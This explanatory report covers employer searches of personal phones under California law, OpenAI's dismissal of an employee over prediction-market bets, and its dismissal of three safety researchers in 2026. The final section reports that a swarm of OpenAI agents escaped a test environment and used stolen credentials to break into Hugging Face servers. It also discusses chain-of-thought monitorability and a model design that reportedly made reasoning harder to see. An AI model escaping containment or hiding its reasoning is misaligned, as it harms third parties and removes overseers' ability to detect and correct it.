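Personal phones are harder for the company to reach. Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. That rule applies to the government, and Littler, a law firm that represents employers, points out that a private employer needs no warrant to search an employee's personal smartphone. The law is less certain for public employers. In the Ninth Circuit's *Larios v. Lunardi* (2021), one judge doubted that a public employer could search a personal phone without a warrant unless the employee had agreed or otherwise given up their privacy.

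A private company doesn't need a warrant, but that doesn't entitle it to take an employee's phone. It normally has to ask, and California limits what it can ask for. *Labor Code section 980*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars employers from requiring or requesting that employees hand over passwords to personal social media, open it in the employer's presence, or divulge what it contains. The law's definition of social media includes texts, instant messages, email and photographs, so it covers private chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

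An exception preserves an employer's existing right to ask an employee to disclose personal social media if it reasonably believes the material is relevant to a misconduct investigation. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

Lawyers and employers' groups read this exception more broadly than its literal wording. CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account* advises that an employer can require an employee to log in during an investigation. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, extends the exception to usernames and passwords. But the exception mentions only requests to "divulge" material, and the bans on asking for passwords and on watching an employee log in are in separate provisions. On the narrower reading, a lab could ask for copies of relevant messages but couldn't insist on watching the employee log in.

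The narrower reading fits the text better, because the legislature listed three prohibited requests and the exception uses the wording of only one. Which reading applies would matter for a request like the one OpenAI's security team reportedly made in September 2026, when it asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

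Company phones and laptops have weaker protection. The statute lets an employer ask for the password to a device it issued, which is a good reason not to keep private messages on one.

Section 980 bars an employer from dismissing, disciplining or threatening an employee for refusing a request that violates the section. If the request falls within the exception, the section doesn't protect the employee, and an at-will employer can treat the refusal as a failure to cooperate. An employee in a meeting with the security team therefore has to guess whether a court would apply the exception. Even an employee who guesses correctly may not get help quickly, because, as Fisher Phillips notes, the state's Labor Commissioner doesn't have to investigate every alleged violation.

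Investigators may also treat a missing phone as evidence. Advocate Magazine's *Deflategate and the California workplace* is named after the National Football League's suspension of quarterback Tom Brady over underinflated footballs. The league held the destruction of Brady's phone against him, and a federal appeals court upheld the suspension in 2016. That case arose under a players' union agreement, but an at-will employer has even more freedom to hold a missing phone against an employee.

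An employee who refuses to unlock a phone may well be innocent and simply want to keep medical information or family messages private. The phone may also contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator, so a search for leaks could expose a protected disclosure. Requesting one conversation between two dates would reduce these risks and be easier to defend as relevant than requesting access to the whole device.

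### Can a lab investigate itself?

In-house investigators know the company's systems and can start immediately. They also don't have to share confidential information with another firm, which is an advantage when investigating a suspected leak. In an ordinary case, such as a stolen laptop, the company has no obvious interest in blaming the wrong person. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, and it designates Compliance as the impartial function that oversees reports under European whistleblower law.

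An internal investigation is harder to keep impartial when the information at issue would embarrass the company. Suppose an employee leaks evidence that executives hid a dangerous incident. The usual conflict check can exclude an investigator who is a friend of the accused, but every in-house investigator works for the company whose conduct is in question. An investigator might still report accurately on who sent what. That conflict of interest is more likely to affect what the investigation covers and whether anyone treats the hidden incident as a reason for leniency.

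AIWI has doubts about Compliance's independence. It also found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's 2026 policy to a separate process for cases involving senior leaders, which it considers a requirement of California's frontier AI law. OpenAI may have such a process internally. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's best interest, not the whistleblower's.

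Outside counsel can reduce some of the pressure on in-house investigators, because a law firm doesn't depend on the company's executives for promotion. It may also have more experience with difficult interviews. It can report directly to independent directors, as when OpenAI's board commissioned WilmerHale to review the events around Sam Altman's removal in 2023. The gain in independence is much smaller if management hires the firm, sets its questions and receives its report.

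Outside lawyers who run an investigation usually represent the company or a committee of its board, so an employee who speaks to them is not getting legal advice. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, may allow the company to keep interviews and findings out of a later lawsuit. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for giving no assurance that the company won't use privilege this way, since doing so could weaken a whistleblower's case.

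Hiring outside counsel for every suspected leak would be expensive and slow. It makes more sense when senior executives are involved or the accused employee had recently raised a concern about the company. In the latter case, the law firm would need permission to examine the concern as well as the leak. If it is asked only whether the employee sent a file, it can answer honestly without examining what the file revealed about the company.

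## Trading on company secrets: the OpenAI dismissal reported in February 2026

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee after an internal investigation into their activity on prediction markets, including Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. OpenAI disclosed very little of what it found. But it is well known that employees can use company secrets to profit from such bets, which explains why a lab would ban them.

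### How a launch date becomes money

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Until then, traders buy and sell it at a price between zero and $1. A price of 85 cents means, roughly, that traders think the event is 85% likely.

In October 2025, a brand-new wallet bet $40,000 that OpenAI would launch a web browser before the end of the month, and made $7,000 when it did, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. That profit implies an average price of about 85 cents. Ignoring fees, the trade works like this:

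- At 85 cents each, $40,000 buys about 47,059 contracts.
- If the browser launches in time, they pay $47,059, a profit of $7,059.
- If it doesn't, they pay nothing and the buyer loses the whole $40,000.

The expected profit is the number of contracts multiplied by the gap between the true probability and the price. If the launch is 85% likely, the gap is zero and the bet makes nothing on average. For a buyer who has seen the launch plan and can be 99% sure, the gap is 14 cents per contract, or about $6,600 in total. The profit comes from other traders, who paid 15 cents for the opposite side of each contract and together lose the $7,059 that the buyer gains if the bet wins.

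Inside knowledge is worth more when the public is less certain. At 20 cents, the same $40,000 would buy 200,000 contracts and yield a profit of $160,000, although an order that large would probably push the price up before it was filled. A trader who knows that a launch has slipped can also profit by betting against it.

An employee would find it much easier to profit from a launch date on a prediction market than on the stock market. A prediction contract pays on the date alone, whereas OpenAI was a private company, and a new browser might barely have moved its share price even if it had been listed. JD Supra's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees to Wager on Anything at Any Time*, a guide for employers, lists other company events that people have bet on, such as when a chief executive will resign and which firms will announce a public share offering. It puts total trading on prediction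 markets in 2025 at about $28 billion.

Some people in the prediction-market industry used to welcome informed bets. Gizmodo quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, as telling Axios in 2025 that the platform "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If insiders trade, the price becomes a more useful forecast for everyone who reads it without betting.

A large bet by an insider can move the market price, which rivals can see, so the employee may in effect disclose confidential information as well as use it. Such bets are also dangerous at a company that tests its products for serious risks, because someone who has bet on a launch by the end of the month has a personal reason to oppose a delay, even if the tests go badly.

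### What OpenAI confirmed

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message in early 2026. According to the WIRED extract on Slashdot, Simo wrote that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told WIRED that company policies forbid "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". WIRED called the dismissal the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

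These two statements establish that OpenAI dismissed an employee, what it accused the employee of, and which rule it applied. Because OpenAI withheld the employee's name and the details of the trades, outsiders don't know how much the employee staked or won, on which events, or when. They also don't know how OpenAI discovered the bets, how the employee responded, or whether the company told a regulator.

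Simo's phrase "in connection with" would cover an employee who placed bets or one who passed a date to a friend who placed them. WIRED describes an investigation into the employee's own activity, which makes it more likely that the employee placed the bets. The "e.g." means that platforms other than Polymarket may also have been involved.

The missing dates matter for judging whether the dismissal was fair. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently updated its policy to explicitly ban bets based on confidential information, and then dismissed a worker who violated it. If the employee traded after the update, they had clear notice. If the trades came earlier, OpenAI would have had to rely on a more general rule, such as its ban on using company information for personal purposes. That would still be a reasonable basis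 for discipline, since few employees could think their job included betting on a secret launch date, but the employee could fairly have complained that the company wrote the specific rule afterwards.

It is hard to judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing how much money was involved. Dismissal is easy to defend if the employee made $50,000 by betting on an unannounced launch. A warning might have been enough for a single $20 bet, though a lab could argue that it cannot trust someone who bets any amount on its secrets.

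### Which law covers the bet

The law on the employee's bets is less clear than OpenAI's rule. Insider trading means trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to the person or company it came from. As an at-will employer, OpenAI could dismiss the employee whether or not the bets were illegal.

The best-known American rules on insider trading cover securities, such as shares and bonds. A contract on a browser's launch date gives the buyer no stake in OpenAI, so those rules may not apply. Labs that go public will face the same gap. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* discusses Anthropic's preparations to list its shares and warns that the preset trading plans public companies use to control staff share sales do not cover prediction markets.

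The boundary may move. By October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026). Contracts on corporate earnings were raising new questions about federal oversight. These are much closer to securities than a bet on a browser is, because earnings directly affect share value.

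The more relevant regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, swaps and similar contracts. Its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, prohibits manipulative schemes and trading on misappropriated confidential information, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* explains. To apply it to a bet on a launch date, the CFTC would have to show roughly four things:

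- The contract is of a kind that commodities law covers.
- The trader used information that was not public and that mattered to the price.
- The trader owed a duty of trust or confidence to the source of the information, and broke it by trading.
- The trader acted knowingly or recklessly.

The third requirement makes this a law about misappropriation, which here means taking information for a purpose its owner did not allow. Commodities law generally lets a business trade on what it knows about its own plans, so a farmer can sell grain futures knowing that the harvest looks good. The employee's position is different because the launch date belongs to the company. Gibson Dunn warns that betting on confidential company information can violate a duty the employee already owes. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement and its ban on personal gain would help prove that duty in a federal case. A stranger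 who noticed the employee's trade on the blockchain and copied it would owe OpenAI no such duty.

Proving the second requirement can be difficult because a trader may have guessed correctly or combined public clues. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* describes practical challenges in applying Rule 180.1 to trades that inside information may have influenced, but predicts that enforcement will increase.

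The first requirement is in dispute in the criminal case of a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet through Polymarket on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president. Prosecutors argue that the contracts are swaps, a category that includes contracts on events with a potential economic or commercial consequence. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors maintained that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and qualify despite two earlier appeals court rulings on what counts as a swap. A product launch seems an easier case because its consequences are plainly commercial, but a ruling that narrowed the definition could still weaken the CFTC's position on bets about AI labs.

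Prosecutors could instead charge wire fraud, which doesn't depend on whether the contract is a swap. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was property, and that a reporter who used it for stock tips had defrauded the paper. A lab's launch plans could be property in the same sense.

### Offshore platforms

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, is an exchange regulated by the CFTC. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan et al., 2026) explains that contracts on such an exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that Polymarket officially barred Americans from its international platform and has been introducing a separate American one under CFTC regulation. An OpenAI employee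 in San Francisco who bet on the international platform would therefore have broken the platform's terms as well as their employer's.

Polymarket's offshore platform gives insiders less protection than its location suggests. American prosecutors have charged people over trades on Polymarket, including a defendant who lives in Switzerland. In April 2026, Polymarket said that insider trading has "no place" there, a very different position from Coplan's remarks the year before. It is still uncertain how the courts will rule in these cases.

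### Enforcement since February 2026

On February 25, 2026, Kalshi announced penalties against two traders, and the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory about the cases the same day. The law firm Katten called the advisory unusual. In April the CFTC filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, according to the law firm Lowenstein. The defendant was Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier in the Maduro case. He pleaded not guilty to criminal charges that month (PBS NewsHour, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he turned $33,000 into more than $400,000.

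That case has moved slowly because of the legal questions. In October a Manhattan judge was still considering whether the bet counted as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). By early December Van Dyke was due to stand trial, and whether the contracts are swaps was still to be decided there (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

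The closest parallel to OpenAI's case involves Google. On May 27, federal prosecutors announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) describes this as the second known federal criminal case over trades on a prediction market. The CFTC also brought civil claims.

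*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Spagnuolo looked up confidential search data with an internal tool, then bet on markets about Google under the alias "AlphaRaccoon". Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, Spagnuolo allegedly risked about $2.75 million through the account and made about $1.2 million. The tool carried a red "Google Confidential" banner, and Spagnuolo had certified that they understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies. Prosecutors included these details because they help to show that Spagnuolo had a duty and intended to break it. In an ordinary disciplinary case, they would also be the best evidence that the employee had been told the rules. The press release labels the facts as allegations, and none of them has been tested at trial.

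In August, Tupikova reported that Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In September, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). OpenAI's dismissed employee has not been publicly linked to any prosecution. The bets may still have been unlawful, since prosecutors choose which cases to bring and investigations can take months.

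New rules have come more slowly than prosecutions. The CFTC published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on event contracts, which asks for comments before the agency drafts a rule. A bill from Congressman Ritchie Torres would restrict bets by government officials but not by corporate employees, according to Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem* (2026), a blog post from the week of the OpenAI news. By June, the platforms were trying to curb insider trading themselves under pressure from Congress, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

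### Trading bans at other companies

Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses in early 2026, around the time of OpenAI's dismissal, and few had an explicit rule on such trading. Google declined to comment, less than three months before prosecutors charged its engineer. United Airlines considered its general ban on using one's position for personal gain broad enough. Few of America's largest listed companies later updated their rules, according to Bloomberg Government, and those that did usually put the change in an insider-trading policy or code of conduct.

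Only OpenAI, among the frontier labs, appears to have publicly confirmed a rule that names prediction markets. The others may have similar internal rules, and even if they don't, their general confidentiality terms would probably cover the same behaviour. Google's terms did, if the allegations against Spagnuolo are true.

Banks have gone further than OpenAI. In July 2026 Goldman Sachs banned staff from betting on whole categories of events, including those involving specific companies and elections, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (2026). A breach of Goldman's rule is easier to prove, because evidence that an employee placed the bet is enough. OpenAI's rule, at least as its spokesperson described it, also requires evidence that the employee used confidential information, so someone who bets on a launch because of a newspaper article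 hasn't broken it.

A lab could copy the bank and forbid all bets on AI companies. This rule would be simpler to enforce and easier to follow, since staff would not have to work out whether a rumour was confidential. It would also forbid harmless bets based on public news, but that seems a small sacrifice for people with regular access to launch plans.

### What Unusual Whales found

WIRED's report on the dismissal also included an analysis by Unusual Whales of bets on OpenAI since March 2023. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, using criteria that included the account's age, its trading history and the significance of the investment. The suspicious bets concerned the release dates of products such as Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

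The browser bets are the most striking. In the last 40 hours, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486, all on the correct outcome, for an average of about $23,800 each. New users don't often start with bets that large, but an insider has a good reason to open a new wallet, because an old one might reveal who owns it.

Altman's return is a weaker example. In November 2023, two days after the board removed him, someone used a new wallet to place a bet that made over $16,000 when he came back. The wallet was never used to trade again. But newspapers were already reporting that weekend that investors wanted Altman reinstated, so a gambler who followed the news could have made the same bet.

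Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a similar pattern in December 2025, when four accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The $40,000 browser bet came to light through Insider Finder, a tool from the analytics company Polysights. These reports may not be independent of the Unusual Whales analysis, since different tools can flag the same wallet.

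Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in finding suspicious trades. In January 2026 it launched its own tool for detecting them on Polymarket, as Bloomberg Government's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026) reported. That is a reason to ask how the firm chose its criteria and how many innocent traders' wallets they would flag. It doesn't make the firm's figures wrong, and anyone can look up the trades.

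Matt Saincome, the firm's chief executive, said that so many new wallets making the same bet "raises a real question about whether the secret is getting out", which is a sensible reading of the browser trades. He also told WIRED that insider trading is "happening all over the place", a claim that needs far more evidence than one cluster.

### How much a cluster proves

Suspicious clusters of bets can form without a leak. Journalists may publish a rumour of a launch, or users may spot clues in an app's code. One gambler may split a bet across several wallets. Traders also copy each other. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that large traders and bots bought heavily into positions that suspected insiders had taken first, around strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Copying could turn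 one insider's bet, or one lucky guess, into a cluster. It explains the 13 browser wallets less well, because established traders and bots usually have a trading history.

A cluster of new wallets is stronger evidence of insider trading if such clusters rarely form without a leak. As an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI and similar companies hold 100 launches, and insiders trade before 10 of them. Half of those 10 produce a visible cluster, so a screen correctly flags five. The table shows what happens to the other 90 launches, depending on how often clusters form without a leak.

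| Chance of a cluster without a leak (invented) | Leaked launches flagged | Other launches flagged | Share of flags that are real leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| 20% | 5 | 18 | 22% |

The same cluster could therefore mean that a leak is likely or fairly unlikely. To choose between the rows, an analyst would need to know how many new wallets made large bets on OpenAI launches and lost, and how many clusters formed before launches that had clearly stayed secret. WIRED's published figures include neither number. If dozens of new wallets regularly bet large sums on the wrong date, the 13 that bet on the right one would be much less remarkable.

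A second problem is that searching many events makes it more likely that a cluster will turn up by chance. Suppose nobody leaks anything and each launch has a 2% chance of producing a cluster. Across 30 launches, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. An analyst who searches all 30 and publishes the most dramatic cluster could easily be publishing a coincidence.

The risk grows if the analyst chooses the criteria after looking at the data. Forty hours is a slightly odd window. There may be a good reason for it, but if the analyst also tried 24, 48 and 72 hours, and several definitions of a new wallet, each attempt was another chance to find a pattern. In the example, these extra attempts would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% towards 10% or more.

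Repeated clusters are better evidence than a single one, provided false alarms are rare. If nothing leaked, four or more clusters would occur in 30 launches about 0.3% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but about 35% of the time at 10%, using the same invented rates as before. Unusual Whales flagged bets on several launches, which supports the suspicion that someone was trading on OpenAI's secrets. Given the size and timing of the browser bets, a leak before that launch seems more likely than not, but the published figures don't support a much more precise estimate.

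### From a wallet to a person

Polymarket runs on the Polygon blockchain, whose public ledger shows which wallet bought which contract, when, and for how much, as well as the money moving into and out of each wallet. The ledger doesn't contain the owner's name, employer or reason for the bet. A cluster of 13 wallets could belong to 13 people or to one, so VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) goes beyond the evidence when it describes the browser trades as coordinated.

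Tracing the money behind a bet seldom reveals who placed it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. The group found that the trail often ends at a company that holds funds for thousands of customers. That company may know whose money it was, but an outsider would need a subpoena to find out.

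Even if a wallet's owner had inside information, they might not work at OpenAI. Launch dates can reach business partners, contractors, advertising agencies, and journalists under embargo. An employee might also tell a partner or flatmate, who then bets without the employee knowing. The employee may then have broken the rule on disclosure but gained nothing.

The dismissed employee may have owned one of the 60 flagged wallets, several of them or none. OpenAI hasn't linked the person to any wallet, and Simo's message did not limit the bets to Polymarket. WIRED reported the dismissal and the wallet analysis together, and some Slashdot commenters treated them as one story. One assumed that the employee had opened all 13 browser wallets, and another that they had risked their career for the $16,000 won on Altman's return, but the published evidence supports neither claim.

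OpenAI could have identified the employee without tracing trades on the public blockchain. A colleague may have reported them, they may have used a work laptop, or they may have confessed. In the Google case, LatestLY's *US Justice Department Charges Google Engineer* reports that the authorities credited both the blockchain and Polymarket's cooperation. An employer has no general right to that cooperation from a platform.

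### Kalshi's case against a MrBeast editor

The same week that WIRED reported the OpenAI dismissal, Kalshi published its account of an insider who had bet on a popular YouTube streamer's videos. News reports identified the streamer as MrBeast, whose company is Beast Industries. Kalshi didn't name the trader, an editor on the show, in its announcement, but Roberts (2026) did in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*.

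Kalshi said it found the editor through its software, which flagged almost perfect success in bets at long odds, and through tips from other users who had seen unusual activity in the public trading data. Kalshi then froze the account before the editor could withdraw any profit, and established where the editor worked.

| | OpenAI employee | MrBeast editor |
|---|---|---|
| What the bets were about | Not disclosed | MrBeast's videos |
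| Sum traded | Not disclosed | About $4,000 |
| Profit | Not disclosed | Over $5,000 |
| How the investigator found out | Not disclosed | Surveillance software and tips from users |
| Penalty | Dismissal | $20,397.58 and a two-year suspension from Kalshi; later dismissal by the employer |
| Report to a regulator | Not disclosed | Kalshi reported the case to the CFTC |

The editor's record is also stronger statistical evidence than the records of most of the flagged OpenAI wallets. By luck alone, a trader would win five independent bets in a row at 20% odds about once in 3,125 attempts. A single bet at 85 cents should win 85% of the time without any inside information. If a wallet trades once and disappears, there is no run of results to test, however suspicious the timing.

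Kalshi published the sums, so readers can judge the penalty. It said the fine was five times the initial trade, which is severe but not absurd for someone who allegedly knew the answers in advance. In the other case Kalshi announced that day, a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on their own candidacy was fined ten times the trade and banned for five years. Readers can compare the two cases and ask why the smaller bet led to a longer ban, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give enough detail for such a comparison.

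An exchange is better placed than an employer to publish these facts. It holds the complete trading record, must report such cases to the CFTC, and wants customers to believe its markets are fair. An employer may know only what its investigation uncovered, and has reasons to keep personnel matters private.

Beast Industries is therefore a fairer comparison with OpenAI than Kalshi is. *Mr Beast fires video editor who Kalshi said had 'near-perfect' trading record* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company put the editor on leave, then dismissed them in early March and announced an independent investigation. The company confirmed the dismissal openly, but Kalshi had disclosed the sum traded, the fine and the method of detection. Beast Industries also called on Kalshi and its competitors to share their findings more openly. If OpenAI's employee had placed the same bets on Kalshi and been caught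 by the exchange, the public might now know how much they staked.

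## Sharing information with outside safety researchers: the OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Much of the dispute is about what they told safety researchers outside the company. OpenAI had invited some of those outsiders in and needed its staff to talk to them, which makes this case harder to judge than the prediction-market case, in which it dismissed an employee for using company secrets for private gain. Nobody has publicly suggested that the three researchers made any money.

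### The suspected leak

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ABC News reported. OpenAI let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical point of contact for the outside investigators, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR released a detailed report in late August.

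Korbak and Balesni had a second subject in common, chain-of-thought monitorability. A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It is monitorable if people can read it and notice when the model is planning something it shouldn't.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model's design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's summary of later Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked internal design details and began looking for the source.

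At the time, outsiders were pressing OpenAI to be more open. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked on 9 September whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings.

### When OpenAI dismissed them

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed them that day. Free Press Journal says the dismissals also took place on 1 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published on 8 October, that the company had fired them "last week". OpenAI used the same words on 9 October.

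Both statements point to the week of Monday 28 September, so OpenAI could have told one or more of the employees a day or two before the news came out. A date earlier in September doesn't fit. Reports that place the dismissals in September may stem from confusion with the security team's meetings. The best-supported date is 1 October.

The Wall Street Journal's first version of the story named nobody. The Journal later added the three names and cited anonymous sources, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers wrote in their letter that they had not told the media about the dismissals.

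### OpenAI's case

In its first statement, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI accused the researchers of violating "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". An employee can break a policy on "accessing" information by opening a document, even without showing it to anyone. OpenAI told CBS News that the researchers had acted "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

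OpenAI replied to the letter on X on 9 October, referring to a "thorough investigation" and "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

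OpenAI's case is coherent, since a lab can't supervise every conversation and has to trust the people who know how its unreleased models work. Several small breaches may damage that trust more than one serious mistake. OpenAI may also have good reason to withhold details that would expose the information it is trying to protect. But it has published only its conclusions, and has not identified a document, a date or the wording of the rule.

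OpenAI also describes the three as a group, although they say it gave them different reasons. The published statements don't show how the alleged violations divide among Korbak, Wang and Balesni. If, for example, one employee broke the rules five times and two others broke them once each, a company could truthfully call the seven violations a pattern, but that would be unfair to the two who made a single mistake.

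If the phrase "beyond what's outlined in the letter" is true, the researchers' letter could be accurate in every detail and still be an incomplete defence. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

### Korbak: contact with METR

The researchers argue in their letter that they acted within "the working norms of the time", then defend each person's conduct separately.

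Korbak says in his defence that contact with METR was part of his job. Forlini reports his account that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him which messages were the problem or when he had sent them.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and write that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say that close contact with the outside investigators was essential for building trust, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

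Korbak's role is good evidence that OpenAI wanted him to talk to METR, but not that every message was acceptable. An auditor's point of contact has to answer questions, but could still go too far by sharing an unrelated product plan.

OpenAI's explanation to Fortune did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Korbak says he received. OpenAI's statement to NPR may be closer to his account, since misconduct that went "beyond" work with an evaluation group would normally include some of that work. But "beyond" comes from NPR's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

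### Balesni: work with other companies

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable, which would have been hard to do without talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He also understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

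Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI told him in the exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and replied, "I never shared company IP."

Balesni's denial that he shared intellectual property and OpenAI's public accusation that he shared sensitive information could both be true. Intellectual property usually means things like inventions, code and trade secrets, while "sensitive information" could include an unannounced decision or an account of a disagreement between executives.

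The work also makes it hard to decide what to remove. Proposing that labs avoid models whose reasoning people can't read gives away very little. But negotiating an actual limit requires describing the designs it would rule out, and a rival might learn from that description what OpenAI is building. Balesni may have judged this well, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the materials and knowing what the recipients already knew.

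Approval from his managers would be a strong defence if they knew what he was sharing, but a weaker one if they had only agreed that he should work on a joint commitment. The letter describes coordination and support but includes no claim that anyone approved particular documents.

### Wang: an executive's email

Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason for her dismissal, so her case, as she describes it, is not about outside researchers.

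According to the letter, the company had given her that access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox showed the executive's messages alongside her own without indicating whose they were. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

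OpenAI should be able to check most of this. IT records would show when Wang first asked to have the access removed, and the executive would know whether she reported the mistake. But the logs couldn't show whether she realised whose message she was opening.

If Wang's account is accurate and complete, dismissal was a very harsh penalty for one wrong click that she reported immediately. OpenAI might have evidence that she opened other messages or used what she read. The company claims the breach was wider than the one acknowledged in the letter, which suggests it has further evidence, but it hasn't said whether that claim applies to Wang.

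The three also deny leaking to The Information. They argue that they had no motive because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. This is reasonable, though people worried about a model do sometimes go to the press. The three also say they had heard rumours inside OpenAI about sharing a board-level memo. Nobody at the company had raised the memo with them, and they believe the rumours are based on a mistaken assumption.

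### The Signal messages

On 23 October, Hindustan Times republished another Wall Street Journal report on the case as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). The report said the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected the researchers of giving details of its internal model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research. The security team asked to see their phones and Signal chats and found that some of them had been messaging Greenblatt, reportedly using disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules, and Greenblatt has also denied the allegation.

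OpenAI reportedly found that some of the researchers were in contact with Greenblatt on Signal, but it only suspected that the messages contained model designs. Free Press Journal doesn't report which of the three had used Signal this way or whether investigators recovered any messages.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt. Signal lets users set a timer that deletes messages, and some people use it for all their chats because they worry about hackers or a stolen phone. Someone leaking secrets would find the timer just as useful. Once the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained confidential information.

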